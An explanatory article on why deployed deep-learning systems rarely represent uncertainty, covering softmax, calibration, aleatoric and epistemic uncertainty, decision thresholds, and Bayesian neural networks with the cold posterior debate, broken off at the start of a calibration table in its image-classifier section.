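# Why deployed deep-learning systems rarely represent uncertainty

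## What a neural network's output says about uncertainty

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure, which comes from statistics, tunes the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers of weights, underlies most current systems that recognise images, interpret medical scans or write text. During training, a network for sorting photographs outputs a probability for every label on its list, and the procedure scores those probabilities. Yet the products built on such networks mostly return one label, answer or action, with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, starts from the observation that machine learning models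 always make a prediction, even when it will probably be inaccurate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis, traces this practice to classical supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), which often assumes that a model should output a single best prediction.

Classifiers compute probabilities, but these are dropped somewhere between training and use. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge give two formulas, one for judging a classifier and one for training it. Developers judge a classifier by its error rate, which is how often its highest-scoring label is wrong on examples held back from training. They cannot train on the error rate because it jumps as the weights change, and gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, requires a quantity that changes smoothly. They train on the softmax cross-entropy instead.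 On this account, the probabilities are only a means to a good error rate. The notes also give another account, in which the network is a statistical model of the labels and the top label is just one of the things a user can read from it.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. Logits can be negative and can add up to anything, and Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, pointed out that typical network outputs therefore break the axioms of probability. The usual remedy is the softmax function. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, credits it to Bridle, whose *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs* (1989) tied neural networks to statistical pattern recognition. For a label k out of K, with logit z(k), the softmax probability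 is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Softmax takes the exponential of each label's score, or logit, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other formulas would also give positive numbers that sum to one, but the lecture note prefers softmax because it gives the probabilities that maximise the average score plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Softmax therefore favours high-scoring labels while still giving the others some probability.

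Training then uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. Suppose the training set holds three photographs, and the network gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the examples are independent, the likelihood of the whole set is the product, 0.108. Products of millions of probabilities are awkward to compute, so programmers take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, 0.11 + 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.23. Minimizing this sum maximizes the likelihood. The sum (or its average over the examples) is called the cross-entropy loss, and *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) sets out the equivalence in full. According to the Cambridge notes, using this loss amounts to fitting the simplest possible model for discrete outcomes by the standard method.

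### Grading a probability

Proper scoring rules give a further reason to take the probabilities seriously. A scoring rule is a way of grading probability forecasts, and it is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. The log score, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, is proper. So is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

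To check this, suppose that 70% of patients with a certain set of findings have an infection, and that a model reports a probability q of infection for each of them. Its expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), and its expected Brier loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². Lower is better for both.

| Reported probability of infection | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss | Accuracy of the label "infected" |
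|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.220 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 70% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.300 | 70% |

Both losses are smallest at 0.70. This doesn't depend on which rows the table includes, because the Brier loss equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)² and the slope of the log loss is zero only where q equals the true frequency. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. The Brier loss has a maximum, while the log loss has no upper limit, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that a wrong prediction made with complete certainty would incur an infinite loss. The last column is the same in all five rows, so counting only correct labels doesn't distinguish between them.

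A network trained on cross-entropy can still give wrong probabilities, even though cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score over all the cases a model might meet, but training lowers the score on a finite set of examples, each with one recorded label. The loss on an example reaches zero only when the recorded label gets probability 1, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, and no finite setting of the weights achieves this. A network large enough to label every training example correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1, even where the true frequency is 0.7.

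A system is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right, matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) defines the usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and another has 400 with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on where the bins are drawn and can hide smaller failures, but researchers have used it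 to show that modern networks with high accuracy often have poor calibration.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. These forecasts lack what statisticians call sharpness, because the probabilities don't move away from the average when the evidence warrants it. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness, which is why Haußmann and colleagues treat them as the more complete test.

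### Chance and ignorance

A predicted probability of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the thing predicted, such as the next roll of a fair die, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. For example, a mushroom identification program trained on only five photographs of a rare species will be unsure about that species, and another five hundred photographs would help.

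The difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful in active learning, for example, where developers choose which unlabelled examples to pay people to label. Paying for more labels on cases that are inherently a toss-up wastes money. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier experiments in which picking examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than picking at random or by a general measure of uncertainty, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

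A softmax value cannot separate randomness in the outcome from uncertainty due to limited data. If someone tosses one coin twice and gets one head, and tosses another 10,000 times and gets 5,000 heads, maximum likelihood estimates a 0.5 chance of heads for both. That single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A Bayesian analysis also centres on 0.5 for both coins, but it keeps a range of possible values that narrows as evidence comes in. With the mild starting assumption that Haußmann and colleagues use in a similar example (a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which leans gently towards the middle), the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.19 for the first coin and 0.005 for the second.

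Like that 0.5, the weights of a trained network are a point estimate. Maximum likelihood yields a single best setting of them instead of a range of settings with probabilities. Other settings may fit the training data about equally well but disagree about a new input. Suppose two settings are equally plausible, and one gives a probability of 0.99 that a dim shape at the roadside is a person, while the other gives 0.40. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.695, but a developer who trained only the first network sees 0.99.

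Haußmann and colleagues express the total variance of a prediction as the average variance within each plausible setting of the weights (the aleatoric part) plus the variance between the predictions of the different settings (the epistemic part). For the roadside shape, with "person" counted as 1 and anything else as 0, the first part is 0.125 and the second 0.087, for a total of 0.212. The first network alone implies a variance of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. With one setting of the weights there is nothing to compare, so the second part is zero however little evidence there is. Recovering it takes inference over the weights, as in Bayesian neural networks, or some other way to find out what else the data would have allowed. Denker and LeCun's 1990 paper already contained a method for computing the mean and spread of the outputs consistent with a given input and the training data, separately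 from turning scores into probabilities.

The gap is worse on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax gives the listed labels probabilities that sum to one, so a network that sorts cats from dogs splits the probability between cat and dog even when the picture is television static. The result depends only on the differences between logits (12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0), so the output doesn't show when every label has a low score. Rabanser notes that the highest softmax value, the most common stand-in for confidence, tends to be too high on ambiguous and unrecognisable inputs. More elaborate methods don't generally solve the problem. Haußmann and colleagues caution that most procedures for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data from the same source as the training data, and that whether they give higher uncertainty on other data depends on the method.

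The two-way split is disputed. Gruber and colleagues, who are mostly statisticians, accept a formal version of it: aleatoric uncertainty is the variance that remains in the outcome once the inputs are known, and epistemic uncertainty is everything else. But they argue that the boundary depends on the choice of inputs. A die roll becomes predictable if one measures its starting position and every rotation, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric becomes epistemic. They add that omitted variables, faulty measurements, missing data and changes in the world after training do not fit neatly into the two categories. They also reject the common assumption that a sufficiently flexible network makes doubts about the form of the model negligible. That holds only if all the relevant features are available and measured without error, which in many applications they are not.

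Haußmann and colleagues agree that for many practical sources of uncertainty the split depends on the model, but they make an exception for quantum randomness such as radioactive decay, which in standard quantum mechanics a richer model would not remove. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) criticize researchers for computing the variance among a model's outputs and presenting it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty without an argument connecting the two. They call this construct drift.

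These objections don't make a single softmax value an adequate measure of uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues would add further sources of uncertainty, which a single set of weights also omits. The dispute does undermine the bare claim that a system's "epistemic uncertainty" is 0.09, because the number means little until someone states which inputs, family of models and method produced it.

### Acting on a probability

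Probabilities matter because people use them to make decisions. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recommends calibrated probabilities even for an application that must pick one category, so that later decisions can weigh confidence against the harm a mistake would cause. Decision theory makes this precise with the expected-loss rule, which selects the action with the smallest expected loss. An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

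Suppose a self-driving car detects something in its lane, and that needless braking has a loss of 1 and hitting a person a loss of 1,000 (the numbers are invented, and the second is arguably far too low). If p is the probability that the object is a person, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/1,001, so the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1%.

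Now suppose the car's software has a perception module that identifies objects and a planning module that chooses what to do. The perception module computes a 95% probability of "other object" and a 5% probability of "person", but passes on only the most likely label, "other object", which the planner treats as safe to drive over. The 5% is fifty times the threshold for braking. Over a hundred such encounters, driving on has an expected loss of 5,000, against 95 for braking every time. The label is correct in 95 cases out of 100, and the probability may be perfectly calibrated. The error occurs when the software passes on the label without the probability, which the planner needs to choose correctly. How software classified a pedestrian was at issue in the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

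Choosing the most likely label also applies the expected-loss rule, in the special case where all mistakes are equally bad, as they are in a photo-labeling competition. Making the same choice when driving implicitly means counting a pedestrian's death as no worse than a needless stop.

When some errors are more harmful than others, this also changes how accurate the probabilities have to be. With a threshold of 0.1%, estimates of 0.05% and 0.5% lead to opposite actions, yet a calibration measure with ten equal-width bins would put both in the lowest bin and register almost no difference. A model can therefore have high accuracy and a small average calibration error even if its probabilities are wrong near the decision threshold.

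Sometimes confidence is so low that the best action is to abstain, either by giving no answer or by handing the case to a person. The classic rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and published his analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In Rabanser's presentation, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a fixed loss c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. If checking a case by hand is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system can follow this rule without estimating every probability accurately, as long as it places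 each one on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the system should answer whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

A single softmax value may put an input on the wrong side of the threshold for abstaining. Chow's rule is optimal for true probabilities, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, for instance because two classes overlap. Novelty rejection applies to inputs that differ too much from the training data. A threshold on softmax probabilities handles overlapping classes reasonably well. But if a novel input gets a softmax value of 0.97, the model will answer under this rule,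 so detecting such inputs requires a separate check of how far they lie from the training data.

### Simplified environments

Dropping the probabilities can do serious harm, yet many capable engineers have done it. This is partly because deep learning developed in simplified environments, where dropping them did little harm. A simplified environment is one in which people have settled in advance the things a system would otherwise have to be unsure about.

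Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress in their textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that people always define the task. The standard image collections define it with a fixed list of labels: 20 classes in Pascal VOC, 80 object categories in COCO, and 1,000 classes in the most widely used part of ImageNet. Every test picture belongs to one of the classes, so "none of these" is never the right answer. The test data also come from the same source as the training data, which removes much of the ignorance that a single set of weights does not represent. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that models generalise well under that condition, given enough data and suitable built-in assumptions, but usually work much worse under a distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differ from its training data.

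For systems that act rather than label, the simplification is in the reward, the number that training maximises. In a video game, the reward is the score, and nobody has to wonder whether it reflects what the player wants, because the point of the game is to get a high score. A household robot has no such number until somebody writes one down or estimates it from human behaviour, and either way it may be wrong.

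Within those limits, and with every error counted equally, the most likely label is the best output, and reporting the whole distribution would not improve the leaderboard score. The same design causes problems when it is deployed where the labels are incomplete, the data drift and some mistakes are a thousand times worse than others.

How far a given system has moved beyond that design is something one can check, with the same four questions for a car as for a weather model:

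1. Does the system represent uncertainty at all, and if so, does it cover ignorance as well as chance?
2. Does anyone train the system or score it on that uncertainty, or only on its best answer?
3. Does the uncertainty reach the next stage of the software, or the user?
4. Does any action change because of it?

Uncertainty is a first-class component of a system when the answer to all four questions is yes. For the invented perception module, the answer to the first is only partly yes, because its softmax covers chance but not ignorance. The answer to the second is yes, because its developers trained it on cross-entropy. The answer to the third is no, and therefore so is the answer to the fourth. A diagnostic program that prints a well-calibrated percentage beside each finding fails only the fourth question if the clinic follows up every finding in the same way, since the percentage then makes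 no difference to the patient.

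## Bayesian neural networks: a worked-out theory that few products use

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and predicts by averaging over that distribution. This captures the epistemic uncertainty that a point estimate of the weights leaves out.

The theory is more than thirty years old. In a 1990 paper, Denker and LeCun asked what range of outputs the data allowed, and in 1992 David MacKay turned the idea into a practical procedure. According to Antorán Cabiscol's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), MacKay took methods that were exact for simple linear models and extended them to networks by approximating the distribution near the trained weights. Radford Neal, in a 1995 thesis published as a book in 1996, instead sampled from the distribution using a technique from physics. Most later methods take one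 of these two approaches.

### The predictive integral

The calculation starts with a prior, written p(w), which says how plausible each setting w of the weights is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that setting w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the plausibility of each setting after seeing the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

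The prediction for a new input x is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The predictive probability of answer y is its probability under each setting, multiplied by that setting's posterior probability and summed over all settings.

Suppose a network inspects photographs of bridge cables for cracks, and only three settings of its weights are possible. All three start out equally plausible.

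| Setting | Prior | Likelihood of the training data | Posterior | Probability of a crack in a new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.05 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.90 |

With equal priors, each setting's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, 0.040. The averaged prediction is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.375 × 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.90, or about 36%. Ordinary training would keep only setting A, which fits the data best, and the prediction would be 5%. An engineer who sends a climber up whenever the chance of a crack exceeds 10% would send one at 36% but not at 5%.

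The average also depends on the prior. If the engineer had started with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same data would have given an average of 47%.

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) describes ordinary training as a crude version of this calculation that gives all the posterior probability to a single setting of the weights. In Wilson's view, adding a prior doesn't make ordinary training Bayesian, because it still selects one setting, whereas a Bayesian method averages over many. Averaging makes little difference when the data rule out all but one kind of solution, but Wilson argues that this is seldom the case for deep networks. Researchers have found large regions of almost equally good settings that make different predictions on test data.

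### Why nobody can compute it exactly

With three settings, the calculation takes three multiplications. A network with only 100 weights, each limited to ten possible values, has 10^100 settings, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25 million weights. Both the average and p(D), the divisor that makes the posterior probabilities sum to one, require a sum over every setting. No formula gives either sum, because the layers of a network are not linear.

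Trying settings at random doesn't help, because nearly all of them fit the data so badly that they contribute almost nothing. The ones that matter lie around many separate peaks of the posterior, in a space with millions of dimensions. So researchers approximate the posterior, and their methods differ in which part of it they keep.

### Five approximations

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used, starts with a trained network and measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The data constrain the weights more tightly in directions where the loss rises steeply than in directions where it is flat. The method therefore approximates the posterior with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the trained weights, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones.

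The full version needs a number for every pair of weights, which for ResNet-50 means 625 trillion numbers, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practitioners therefore often apply it only to the last layer, which treats everything the earlier layers have learned as certain. Antorán Cabiscol reduced the computation by using a linear approximation of how the outputs respond to the weights and drawing samples with the algorithm that trains ordinary networks. This worked for ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Either way, the bell curve covers only one peak of the posterior.

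Variational inference also uses a simple stand-in for the posterior, but fits it during training. Usually each weight has its own mean and spread, and training adjusts both to reduce the mismatch with the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To predict, the program draws several sets of weights from the stand-in and averages their outputs. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that the stand-in tends to settle around one peak of the posterior. It then misses the disagreement between peaks, so it understates epistemic uncertainty.

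Monte Carlo dropout requires the least change to an ordinary network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off once training ends. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on amounts to a form of variational inference. The program runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the answers. One problem is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training discourages overfitting and how much uncertainty the method reports.

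The more serious problem is that Bayesian neural networks can fail to give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, by Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, tested Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs. Neither gave high uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data, and the same failure appeared on real datasets. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that puts a distribution directly on functions instead of weights, did give high uncertainty on such inputs.

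Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian alternative, though Wilson counts them as approximate Bayesian averaging. Developers train several networks, commonly five, from different random starting weights and average their predictions. The different starting weights lead to different peaks, which the three methods above miss. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard, citing several independent benchmarks, but add that the lead narrows once each member is calibrated. An ensemble can still assign high confidence to a wrong answer about an unfamiliar picture, because nothing in training requires the predictions of networks trained on the same data to differ for that picture.

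Sampling, the method Neal used, follows the theory most closely. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the possible weights, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the main algorithms of this kind need the posterior only up to a constant, so they never have to compute p(D). Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle and gives it a random push, so that it slides a long way across the posterior between samples. Variants that need less computation use a small batch of data at each step and add noise, which introduces some bias. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) advocates sampling but concedes that on a realistic computing budget nobody can guarantee that the walk has converged to the posterior.

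| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, last layer only | One calculation after ordinary training | Little |
| Variational inference | Twice as many numbers to adjust | One run of the network per sampled set of weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | One run per random pattern of dropped units |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five training runs instead of one | Five runs, with five networks in storage |
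| Sampling | About as much again as ordinary training for the newest methods, vastly more for full HMC | One run per stored sample, often hundreds |

### What happens when researchers pay for the real thing

When one of these methods does badly, either the approximation or the theory itself may be at fault. Two groups tried to find out which by approximating the true posterior as closely as they could.

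Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used two tasks. One was sorting small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes, and the other was judging whether film reviews from the IMDB website are positive or negative. For the photographs, they ran a careful batch-based sampler for 1,500 passes through the training data and kept 27 sets of weights. They then raised the posterior to the power 1/T and varied T, called the temperature. T = 1 gives the true posterior, and lower values give a "cold" posterior, one sharper than the evidence justifies.

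In the bridge example, a temperature of 1/10 has the same effect as counting every training photograph ten times. The posterior probability of setting A rises from 50% to 95%, and the predicted chance of a crack falls from 36% to about 8%. The engineer therefore no longer sends the climber, even though there is no new evidence.

Cooling the posterior improved predictions in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, although it ought to have made them worse. On both tasks, the true posterior predicted less well than a single network trained in the ordinary way. For the photographs, accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly once the temperature fell below 1/10, and at 1/10,000 the averaged prediction still beat ordinary training. For the film reviews, the best temperatures lay roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and the calibration error on the photographs, so the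 gain in accuracy did not come with worse probabilities.

Wenzel and colleagues first suspected their sampler. They ran a small test on data generated by the model itself, where T = 1 had to be best on average, and both their sampler and HMC found T = 1 best. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They then looked at the prior, which gave every weight an independent Normal distribution with variance 1. When they drew random weights from it and ran the resulting networks on real photographs, a typical network favoured the same few classes whatever the picture showed, so a prior that was vague about weights implied a strong assumption about predictions. Changing its variance did not fix the problem, and the experiments left the cause open.

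They also found that earlier papers had been using cold posteriors for years, in two cases because of mistakes in the code.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used far more computing power. They ran HMC with the full training set at every step, on 512 of Google's specialised chips, using the same film reviews and a similar image network. For CIFAR-10 they ran three separate walks, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240, or 720 in total. Each sample took 70,248 steps. Including the discarded samples, that is equivalent to more than 60 million passes of ordinary training through the 40,960 training pictures. Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary image network for 200 passes, so the same computation would train about 300,000 such networks. Izmailov and colleagues intended their results as a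 reference for judging other methods, not as a practical method.

Even this answer was approximate. By a standard check, the walks agreed well for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly not settled.

On familiar data, the results supported the theory. At T = 1, HMC was more accurate than a single network or an ensemble of 50 on both CIFAR collections and the film reviews, and it gave more probability to the correct answers. Its calibration was similar to the ensembles'. Many of the individual samples were probably overconfident, and for some test pictures the probability of the true label swung between near 0 and near 1 during the walk. Averaging the samples still gave sensible predictions.

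Better inference did not by itself produce a network whose confidence drops reliably on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers and measured how often an unfamiliar picture got lower confidence than a familiar one. HMC scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A specialised method that measures distance from the training data scored 0.99. On blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, HMC did worst of all the methods compared.

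### Explanations for the cold posterior

Izmailov and colleagues saw little sign of the cold posterior effect, and traced Wenzel and colleagues' result largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of the training pictures. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code without augmentation, the effect went away. A flipped photograph carries some new information but less than a new photograph would, so with augmentation the likelihood no longer has its usual meaning, and some overcounting may be reasonable.

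Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review experiment showed the effect without it. In that experiment, the two groups used different samplers and different priors (a variance of 1 against 1/40). *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that augmentation, an unsuitable prior and curation each produced the effect on their own. Curation means keeping the clear examples and discarding the doubtful ones when assembling a dataset, which makes each label more reliable than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect, and that the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify.

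*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) offers a condition that covers several of these cases. A wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it puts too much probability on settings that explain the data poorly. Cooling shifts probability back to the settings that fit.

Whatever the cause, a developer who has computed a good approximation to the posterior may still have to tune the temperature by trial and error, like any other setting. In theory, Bayesian inference makes the best use of the data if the prior and the likelihood are right, but in deep learning they are usually convenient guesses.

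### Why most developers train one network

The first argument against adoption is the extra computation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) says that Bayesian methods often add significant computation and still need better approximations. The benefit can look small to anyone who measures only accuracy. In Sommer and Rügamer's own table of favourable results, sampling reached 91% accuracy against 90% for an ensemble, using an 11-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, and both reached 77% with a larger network on another image collection. The predicted probabilities did improve in both cases.

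Sommer and Rügamer reply that the objection that sampling takes too long is out of date. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training. According to recent comparisons, some of them their own, it now takes about as long as the training run that supplies its starting point. In one small regression problem, a single walk with 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train.

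Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that prediction is harder to speed up than training. A sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long to run as an ordinary one, even with the work divided among ten processors. Because a company trains a model once but pays for every prediction, matching an ordinary network's training cost removes only the smaller part of the added expense. They want researchers to concentrate on compressing large collections of samples into a few that do nearly the same job.

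Another objection is that the priors are arbitrary. Nobody can say in advance what a single weight in an image classifier should be, whereas a doctor can say something sensible about how common a disease is. Antorán Cabiscol doubts that handcrafted priors on such weights will ever prove useful. Wilson answers that the prior on weights matters only through the prior it implies for the functions the network can compute, and that the network's design already gives this second prior useful structure. He adds that refusing to choose a prior means ignoring epistemic uncertainty altogether, which he thinks is worse than making an imperfect assumption.

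The experiments partly support each side. Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of prior on the film reviews and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and a wide range of variances worked well. But Wenzel and colleagues' random networks each tended to predict certain classes regardless of the input, which shows that a prior can contain strong assumptions that nobody chose.

Most of the progress of the past decade came from training larger networks, each with one set of weights, on more data. Antorán Cabiscol observes that maximum likelihood copes well with that growth, while Bayesian inference does not. Scale may also make averaging unnecessary, because as data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the average over weight settings approaches the prediction of the single best setting.

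But a large dataset can still be small compared with the network. ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for every picture in ImageNet, so the data can leave much about the weights undetermined. Large language models often train on many more words than they have weights, so this argument is weaker for them. Sommer and Rügamer themselves call the benefit for open-ended text unclear, because many different sentences may be good answers, and varied outputs needn't mean the model doesn't know the answer. They see a better case when a language model is used as a classifier, such as to sort patients by urgency.

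They also argue that sampling only part of a model can be enough. In one experiment they cite, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of Llama 3, Meta's language model, while fine-tuning it. The model's score for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, while its loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40. For the largest models, they say that any organisation able to train one can afford to store several copies. That is probably true, but it leaves out the cost of running several copies for every user.

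### A posterior is not a guarantee

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, dispute an assumption both camps tend to share, that a correctly computed posterior measures uncertainty. They start from the known result that Bayes' rule solves an optimisation problem, which trades fit to the data against distance from the prior. Nothing in that problem requires a 90% interval to contain the truth 90% of the time. They would treat the posterior as a weighted collection of models and then test on new data whether its intervals contain the truth as often as they should.

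Melev and Kauermann simulated a linear model with 20 unknown coefficients and only 30 observations. The true coefficients came from a distribution centred on 0, while the priors were centred on values from −10 to 10. The 90% intervals never reached 90% coverage, and under the worst priors they contained the new observation only about half the time. Melev and Kauermann then used 30 further observations to calculate how much to widen the intervals, which corrected the coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. When they left an important variable out of the model, even the widened intervals fell short of 90% coverage.

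People can often tell which coefficients are absurd in a linear model, so a Bayesian could fairly object that no competent statistician would centre a prior on 10 when the coefficients lie near 0. With the weights of a deep network, people mostly can't tell. Enough data eventually overwhelm the prior under a standard theorem, but Melev and Kauermann point out that the theorem has little bearing on models with more parameters than observations. They suggest holding back some data and using it to check the intervals, which is useful even when people disagree about priors.

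### In products

Wenzel and colleagues wrote in early 2020 that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network. That claim may have been too strong even then. Izmailov and colleagues cite 2017 work on predicting clicks on advertisements, which is a commercial task, and companies have little reason to announce how they estimate uncertainty. Six years later, Sommer and Rügamer still describe the practical adoption of sampling as limited, and the successes they collect are benchmark results. Ensembles are more widely used, notably in weather forecasting, though forecasters have their own reasons for using them.

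Bayesian neural networks do best on the first of the four questions. They represent both chance and ignorance, within the limits of the approximation, and give a more complete account of how the two combine than any other approach in deep learning. They also pass the second question in research, where the usual scores include log-likelihood and calibration error as well as accuracy.

Most of this work stops at the third and fourth, since a benchmark ends with a score and no next stage receives the probabilities. Antorán Cabiscol's thesis contains an exception in computed tomography, where a scanner builds a picture of an object from X-rays taken at many angles, and each extra angle adds radiation. The thesis uses a Bayesian network's uncertainty to choose which angles to scan next, and obtains better pictures with a lower dose. The uncertainty reaches the next stage and changes what the scanner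 does, but in a research demonstration, not a hospital.

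## Image classifiers: from a probability to a single label

An ordinary image classifier computes a probability for every label, without the changes to training or running the network that Bayesian neural networks require. The program then discards nearly all of these probabilities in its last step.

An image classifier stores a photograph of a squirrel as a grid of numbers, which give the brightness of each colour at each point. The network's layers turn this grid into one logit per label. If there were only three labels, the logits might be 4 for "squirrel", 1 for "marmot" and 0 for "fox". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The last step, called argmax, picks the label with the highest probability, and the program returns "squirrel".

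A developer who wants only the label can even skip the softmax, because the label with the highest logit always has the highest probability.

### What the leaderboard counted

ImageNet-style scoring counts only whether the top label matches the recorded one. If the recorded label is "squirrel", a network that gives it 94% scores the same as one that gives it 34% and two other labels 33% each. A wrong answer at 99% is penalized no more than a wrong answer at 34%. Researchers also report the top-5 error, which accepts the recorded label anywhere among the five highest, but this too depends only on the order of the labels.

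Researchers who ranked networks this way could therefore miss a change in the quality of the probabilities. To see such a change, they needed a different measure, and most of them chose the expected calibration error. Written as a formula, with n(m) of the n predictions in bin m, it is

ECE = Σ [n(m) / n] × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs and three bins.

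| Bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to the error |
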